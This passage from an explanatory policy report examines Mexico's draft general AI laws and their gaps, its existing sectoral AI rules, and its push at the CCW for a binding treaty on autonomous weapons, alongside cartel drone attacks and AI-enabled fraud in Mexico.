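The commission calculated that Congress would then need to amend 17 existing statutes to match the general law. These probably include data protection, labour, copyright and consumer law, because they already govern much of what AI systems do. Amending them could take longer than passing the general law, since different committees handle each subject.

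In April 2026 El Cronista described a more detailed Senate text, probably a later version of the commission's draft. The offences it treats as most serious include using AI to manipulate politics or elections, running autonomous systems that could seriously harm people, and developing tools mainly meant for fraud or impersonation. It also provides for a National AI Authority, an observatory to detect algorithmic bias, a development fund, and tax incentives for AI projects.

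The commission had said only that it was ready to present a bill, and legislators had been filing AI bills since at least 2023. El Cronista was therefore misleading when it wrote that the Senate had "presented" this proposal and called it the first of its kind in Mexico.

The main designs differ most in who would regulate:

| | Morena bill, 2024 | Commission's draft | Ruiz's bill, February 2026 |
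|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The IFT, with a new advisory commission | Duties split between federation and states; a National AI Authority in the April 2026 text | New agency under the science ministry |
| Scope | AI providers and users, including foreign providers active in Mexico | All levels of government and private use | Public and private use nationwide |
| Penalties | Fines based on income | From a public reprimand to permanent closure, in the April 2026 text | From a reprimand to permanent closure, with fines proportional to harm, risk or gain |
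| Constitutional basis | Existing federal powers | Amend articles 3 and 73 first | Existing powers |

Congress could not pass the 2024 bill as written, because Mexico has since abolished the IFT. Ruiz's agency would avoid that problem, but it would depend on a ministry that also promotes AI research. It would also have to judge other parts of the same government, since its technical opinions would bind federal bodies that want to buy or use AI. It could issue general rules for the public and private sectors, classify systems by risk and investigate complaints. Its work would overlap with that of the ATDT, which already gives opinions on federal technology purchases.

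Ruiz's bill would prohibit collecting personal data by deception, profiling people for political, ideological or social persecution, and manipulating behaviour subliminally. It would also ban AI-generated sexual images of people made without their consent, and recognise "neurorights", protections against technologies that interact with the brain. Companies would have to log and correct incidents of discriminatory bias.

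The bill's enforcement rules are incomplete. Article 42 would make it an offence to use an unauthorised high-risk system, but the bill does not define high risk or explain how to get authorisation. The article would also punish failure to meet certification or registration requirements "in this law", but the bill contains none. Presumably the agency would fill these gaps.

Article 43 has a similar problem. It would let a fine reflect the harm, the risk or the offender's profit, which is sensible because a fixed sum might be trivial for a large company and ruinous for a small one. But the bill sets no minimum, maximum or formula, so a company could argue in court that it had no way of knowing what penalty it faced.

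Ruiz would also give the executive 180 days to publish a national AI strategy, the same amount of time the agency would get to start work. The government might therefore have to finish the strategy before the agency had any staff, even though the agency is supposed to coordinate national AI policy and set up a system for evaluating the strategy.

### 2026: announcements without a bill

The commission came closest to filing in April. On 21 April it said it was ready to present a bill, and on 30 April it announced that it was preparing a legal framework with a national plan. The ordinary session ended that week without a comprehensive bill reaching the full Senate.

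Zapata Bello described the law and the plan as "two different instruments", according to Vocero. The law would set basic rules, while the plan would be an executive document to align the work of government, companies, universities and civil society. This division makes sense because a strategy needs budgets and frequent revision, but it also means that a senator cannot deliver the plan, since the executive has to adopt it.

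The missing strategy was the main subject of a debate at UNAM on 22 September. Navarrete Lezama (2026), in *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*, reported three positions:

- **Zapata Bello** wanted a flexible general law based on principles, which would oblige the state to issue a national strategy. The law would distinguish risky systems from those that could regulate themselves.
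- **Hugo Luna**, an MC deputy, also wanted a general law, but a short one that would work as a "flight plan". Separate reforms would handle health, education, finance and intellectual property.
- **Salma Jalife**, president of the think tank Centro México Digital, asked what role Mexico wants in AI in the first place. She pointed to its lack of investment, infrastructure and technical capacity, and questioned regulating systems before understanding them.

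Zapata Bello and Luna hold fairly similar positions. Both want general principles first, and the commission's plan to amend 17 statutes would require much of the sectoral work Luna has in mind. Pablo Pruneda, a legal scholar at UNAM, similarly argued that Mexico should learn from the European, US and Chinese models without copying them, then add rules by sector.

Jalife disagrees more deeply. In 2024 she joined Ricaurte and other experts in calling for a sovereign AI policy. Her colleague Alberto Farca added that Mexico needs strategies for health, education and industry, and that homegrown AI depends on better access to public data. The government has admitted part of the problem. A 2025 presentation on Secihti's website describes public AI policies as varied and not unified.

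Jalife is right that a law cannot create computing power or trained staff. But Mexico has waited for a new strategy since 2018, and harms such as voice-cloning fraud can occur without a domestic AI industry. Mexico could pass a short law against clear abuses now, while detailed duties for developers would benefit more from the capacity she wants. Zapata Bello's proposed obligation would give the strategy a legal basis, though the president could still fulfill that obligation with a weak document.

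On 21 October the commission heard more views at an event called MeetUp Claude, named after US company Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's representative in Mexico argued that rules from countries such as the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexico. A Santander executive spoke about fraud prevention and access to credit, and a director of the medical booking company Doctoralia spoke about automating patient records. All four outside speakers quoted in HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) came from companies. Zapata Bello said the commission was still writing its bill, using contributions from companies, specialists and academics.

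By November the aim was a law before the end of the year. López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, warned that a rushed law could do as much harm as having no rules, and favoured an independent regulator with its own resources. According to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026), the Mexican Academy of Communication said on 24 November that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate AI text, which 12 academics had reviewed. It had also joined a discussion of the Mercado and Benítez bill. The academy was reporting on its whole year, so the Senate text was not necessarily new or formally filed in November.

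As of early December 2026, neither the commission nor Mercado and Benítez appear to have filed their bills. The ordinary session ends on 15 December, so a general law this year is very unlikely, especially if Congress amends the constitution first.

### Rules that already apply

Mexico does have binding rules on some uses of AI. Congress made them by amending laws on particular subjects, much as Luna proposes, but without the general law that would connect them.

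Since June 2025, new labour rules have required digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps to explain to workers in writing how their algorithms affect the assignment of work. Drivers can learn what the app takes into account, but an explanation alone does not make the assignments fair.

Federal reforms also cover the cloning of performers' voices and images, El Economista reports. This matters to Mexico's large dubbing industry, where a company could otherwise train a model on an actor's recordings and stop hiring the actor. The general law on violence against women already addressed sexual deepfakes. Since 2021 it has defined sharing intimate sexual images without consent as digital violence, whether the images are real or simulated. Ruiz's bill repeats much of that definition and adds a ban on creating such images with AI.

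Mexican companies that offer AI services in Europe must follow European rules, so a large exporter may have to classify its systems by risk before any Mexican law requires it.

The states have been more active than Congress. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) counted about 200 state initiatives in August, of which local legislatures had approved 39. These are not all general AI laws, since a state can approve a single new offence in its criminal code. Only two states define AI, so the problem for now is missing definitions rather than the 31 conflicting ones Flores Alcántara fears. Without a definition, a judge may have to decide whether an ordinary photo editor counts as AI before applying a penalty.

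President Sheinbaum was preparing a separate proposal on minors in July 2026, according to El Economista, but it was not yet a bill. Her proposals usually move through Congress faster than an opposition senator's, so new rules for children could well come before the general law.

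## What does Mexico want on autonomous weapons, and how does it face armed drones at home?

Mexico has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2016. It wants to ban those that nobody can properly control and limit the rest. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference gave government experts two more years to work on an agreement and left open whether it will be legally binding. At home, criminal groups have used armed drones against villages, soldiers and police. Public evidence suggests that people fly these drones, so the treaty Mexico wants would not cover the attacks.

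### How one state can block a treaty

The talks take place under the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its weapons rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

The CCW has 128 parties, which hold a Review Conference about every five years. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. The group can recommend rules but can't adopt them.

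The parties must agree to start negotiations, the negotiators must agree on a text, and the parties must then adopt it. Each step needs consensus, meaning that no party objects, so a state that never intends to join a protocol can stop the others from adopting one.

This also happened in 2021, when Russia and a handful of other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of a draft report, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The chair had to issue it as a personal summary. Cuba supports a treaty, so a veto doesn't always come from a state that wants no rules.

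Consensus also gives a state leverage over small matters. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that campaign groups make no accusations against states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way around this. A majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so a majority could probably start talks more easily than finish them.

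### What Mexico would ban and what it would regulate

Mexico's fullest statement is its May 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, which the United Nations published alongside those of other states. Mexico would prohibit autonomous weapons that:

- cannot tell military targets from civilian ones, or fighters from people who have surrendered or are wounded;
- cannot judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
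- have no way to cancel or suspend an attack on the wrong target;
- cause unnecessary suffering.

It would also ban systems that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Most of this restates international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The new part is that a weapon's design could make it illegal before anyone used it.

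Other autonomous weapons would be legal if they were under "meaningful human control". Suppose an army releases a drone to search for tanks and attack any it finds. Under Mexico's rules, a commander would have to limit the area and duration of the search and know enough about the surroundings to approve it. The drone could not change its mission without human verification. Somebody would have to monitor it constantly and be able to switch it off, for example if the target turned out to be a tractor. Mexico also wants human decisions to be "substantive and not merely nominal", which would rule out having an operator approve every target without time to check.

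Constant monitoring is the hardest of these demands for armies to accept. They want autonomy partly so that a drone can keep operating when an enemy jams its radio link, but nobody can monitor or stop a drone that has lost contact. Read strictly, Mexico's rule would ban one of the main military uses of autonomy, and the reply does not address this problem.

Mexico does not think states need an agreed definition before they negotiate. It also objects to the word "lethal" in the official name of the talks, because humanitarian law does not use lethality as a test and would also cover a weapon that blinded or maimed people.

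Mexico gives three reasons for insisting on a treaty: treaties create more commitment and certainty than other agreements, they let all states take part as equals, and they prevent a patchwork of national rules. The first reason is the strongest, because a state can abandon a political declaration without breaking the law. The third depends on the main military powers joining, because otherwise their national rules would still apply to many of the most advanced weapons.

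### The precedents: landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Mexico has often supported treaties that the largest military powers reject. It belonged to the core group that promoted the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, according to Mexico's *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025). States completed those treaties in 1997 and 2008, outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), after consensus-based talks there had produced weaker results or none. The United States and Russia have not joined either treaty.

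Mexico's work on nuclear disarmament predates its work on autonomous weapons. It led the negotiations for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 2018 it ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In October 2025, Buenrostro Massieu (2025), in *Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu, Encargada de Negocios A.I*, urged the UN to address the risks of both autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command systems.

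Supporters of this approach argue that a ban can make a weapon less acceptable even to states that have not joined it. But several European states have moved to leave the mine ban since 2025, and Lithuania has left the cluster-munitions treaty. These moves suggest that members may leave such treaties when they begin to fear an invasion. Mexico told the UN that it deeply regretted such withdrawals.

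### Ten years of diplomacy

Mexico called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at a CCW meeting in April 2016, before the expert group first met. It has since developed a more detailed position that would ban some systems and control others.

In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty. Mexico supported the communiqué. A month later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Ibero-American countries issued a statement that promised to promote negotiations and mentioned the responsibility of non-state armed groups.

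Mexico then turned to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and no single country has a veto. In December 2023, it co-sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The draft of the second, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), listed 16 sponsors, including Mexico, and the draft of the third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), listed 21. These resolutions create no binding weapons rules, but they show how isolated the opponents are.

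In September 2025, Brazil read a statement to the expert group on behalf of 42 states, saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties, including Mexico, and three observers. The number of states had grown to 46 by November, according to Stop Killer Robots.

The statement was weaker than Mexico's position. It called for "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or a political document. That ambiguity probably made it easier for France, Germany and Italy to sign. In October Mexico made clear that it still wanted a legally binding instrument.

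The experts finally agreed on a report in September 2026. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires human judgment and control. Mexico accepted the report but told the preparatory meeting that important elements had been dropped, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on traceability, accountability, predictability, testing and bias, and a clearer definition of human control. Brazil added that the language on prohibitions had become weaker.

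Mexico still considered the agreement enough to work with. Its delegate argued that the group had done its job and that "the time has come to move from deliberation to negotiation".

### The seven-state proposal and what the conference adopted

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they planned three sessions in Geneva in 2027 and a draft by that year's annual meeting. They wanted to build on the elements that all parties had just accepted, and did not propose specific bans.

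On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference committee on the subject, proposed a slower version. His plan kept the protocol but allowed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| | Seven states | Committee chair | Adopted on 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate by consensus" an instrument |
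| Time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Two years |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Binding on states that join | Undecided |

The first two plans allowed similar working time, 25 days and 30. Mexico's main loss was the commitment to a protocol. The experts now have about as much time as Schialer proposed, but they could finish on time and still produce only voluntary guidelines.

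On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

The parties adopted a mandate at the conference, which ended just before 5 a.m. on a Saturday after an all-night session. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) therefore describes the outcome better than Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, but Løvold reported three weeks before the conference that the United States also preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

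Mexico had argued against this outcome in September, when it told the other parties that the next step should not be another cycle of deliberations on the same issues. It could now keep working through the CCW until 2028, or join others in negotiating elsewhere, as it did on landmines. Moving the talks would remove the veto, but several states that favour negotiations, including South Africa, want to keep the subject in the CCW, and the major powers would be less likely to take part elsewhere.

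### The case against binding rules

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and has called the humanitarian concerns behind proposed weapons bans "very often invented".

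In September, the US delegation made a more technical proposal. It wanted a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It is reasonable to want more detail, because a phrase like "human judgment and control" could mean very different things to different armies. But the states had already discussed the issue for more than a decade, and negotiators can settle technical details while they write a treaty.

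Perhaps the most serious practical objection came from Singapore, which said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons did not join. This is a reason to seek their agreement, but doing so also gives those states control over the timetable.

Mexico's *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre Otras medidas de desarme* (2025) responds to the claim that better targeting would protect civilians. It objects that this promotes more efficient militarisation when states should be preventing conflicts. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Mexico's own proposal offers a better answer, because if some autonomous weapons are more accurate, they could pass its tests and remain legal. Their possible benefits are therefore an argument against a total ban, but not against binding rules.

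### Armed drones inside Mexico

Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks with explosives in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in 2023 up to August. The true numbers are probably higher, because residents of some parts of Michoacán, in western Mexico, described almost daily attacks. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

Michoacán is the worst-affected state, and Guerrero, its southern neighbour, has also had many attacks. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel and its rivals fight over territory in both. The army found roughly 2,800 improvised explosive devices between December 2018 and August 2023, about half of them in Michoacán, though that count also includes roadside and car bombs.

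Casualty figures are less clear. The ministry reported that by August 2023, improvised explosives of all kinds had injured 42 soldiers, police officers and suspects that year, compared with 16 in all of 2022. In August 2024 the defence minister acknowledged that drone bombs had killed some soldiers. These numbers are a poor guide to harm among villagers, who may not report an attack if they fear the group behind it.

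Drone attacks have also driven families from their homes in Michoacán and Guerrero. The Universidad Iberoamericana counted about 28,900 people displaced by violence across Mexico in 2024, though many left because of shootings, threats or extortion rather than drones.

Two later incidents show that the problem has spread and that some reports of it are uncertain. On 15 October 2025, three drones carrying explosives hit a state prosecutors' building in Tijuana that housed an anti-kidnapping unit. They damaged vehicles but injured nobody. In February 2026, US authorities briefly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and blamed a cartel drone. News organisations soon reported that the closure had more to do with a dispute over testing an anti-drone laser. President Sheinbaum said Mexico had no information about drones at that part of the border.

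### The government's response

The army has sent anti-drone equipment, mainly radio jammers, to Michoacán. This equipment can protect a base or a patrol more easily than hundreds of scattered villages.

In May 2026, Mexico described its wider work on improvised explosives in *Contribuciones de México al informe del secretario general sobre la resolución 79/53*. The defence ministry has told licensed companies to label explosives and certain chemicals so that investigators can trace them. Officials carry out extra inspections of those companies, and specialist teams destroy devices that they recover from criminal groups. These measures make sense because they apply to the explosives, however they are delivered. Mexico did not say how many thefts the measures had prevented.

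Prosecutors can already charge drone attackers under laws on explosives, murder and organised crime. Legislators have proposed specific or heavier penalties for armed drones. A separate offence could help when police catch someone before an attack, but it would do less to fix the main weakness in Mexican criminal justice, that most crimes go unpunished.

### Is there any AI in these attacks?

There is no confirmed public case of a Mexican criminal group using a drone that selected its own target. Public accounts of the attacks describe people flying drones by remote control. Many commercial drones can hold position or return to their starting point automatically, but these functions don't select targets.

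That could change. Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and in 2025 the press reported that Ukrainian and Mexican authorities were looking into whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn drone skills. In its May 2026 submission, Mexico also warned that knowledge about improvised explosives appears to be moving between conflict zones. This evidence that methods spread is a reason to watch for cartels using autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that they have them.

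Criminals already use AI for fraud. In January 2024 Sheinbaum, then a presidential candidate, denounced a fake video that used her image and voice to promote an investment scam. Criminals in Mexico have also long called people, pretended to have kidnapped a relative and demanded money, and voice cloning can make these calls more convincing. National crime statistics don't separate out the fraud and extortion cases that involve AI, so nobody can reliably say how common they are.

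### What a protocol could do about armed groups

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would not apply to drones under a pilot's control, however harmful, so the attacks in Michoacán and Guerrero would still fall under criminal law.

If criminal groups did acquire autonomous weapons, a protocol could help indirectly. The CCW's 1996 rules forbid states to transfer mines to anyone but authorised state bodies, and require states to punish violations. Similar rules could make military systems harder to obtain. They would be less effective for software and commercial parts, which have many legitimate uses and cross borders easily.

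Applying the protocol directly to the cartels would be harder. Since a 2001 amendment, the CCW can cover armed conflicts within a country, but not riots or sporadic violence. The Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, has classified the fighting between the Mexican state and the Jalisco cartel as an armed conflict, a description Mexican governments have resisted. Even if the protocol applied, cartels would probably not obey it, since they already ignore the law against murder.

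Mexico's diplomats make the connection only in general terms. The *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, on military AI, calls for action against misuse of the technology "inclusive por actores no estatales" (including by non-state actors), but does not mention cartels or attacks in Mexico. The May 2024 reply on autonomous weapons does not discuss criminal groups. The May 2026 submission names organised crime as a user of improvised explosives but does not mention drones.

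New Zealand, one of Mexico's six partners in the October proposal, has been more direct, telling the Secretary-General that non-state armed groups would almost certainly obtain autonomous weapons eventually, for use in "armed conflict, terrorism or crime".

Mexico may have political reasons for its caution. The United States designated several Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations in February 2025, and President Trump has repeatedly raised the possibility of military action against them. A Mexican diplomat who described the cartels as a military threat with advanced weapons could strengthen the argument for intervention.

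The CCW already has a separate expert group on improvised explosive devices, whose work is closer to Mexico's present problem. Its participants share methods for detecting and disposing of these devices and for helping victims. This work applies to a bomb delivered by drone whether a person or a computer chose the target.
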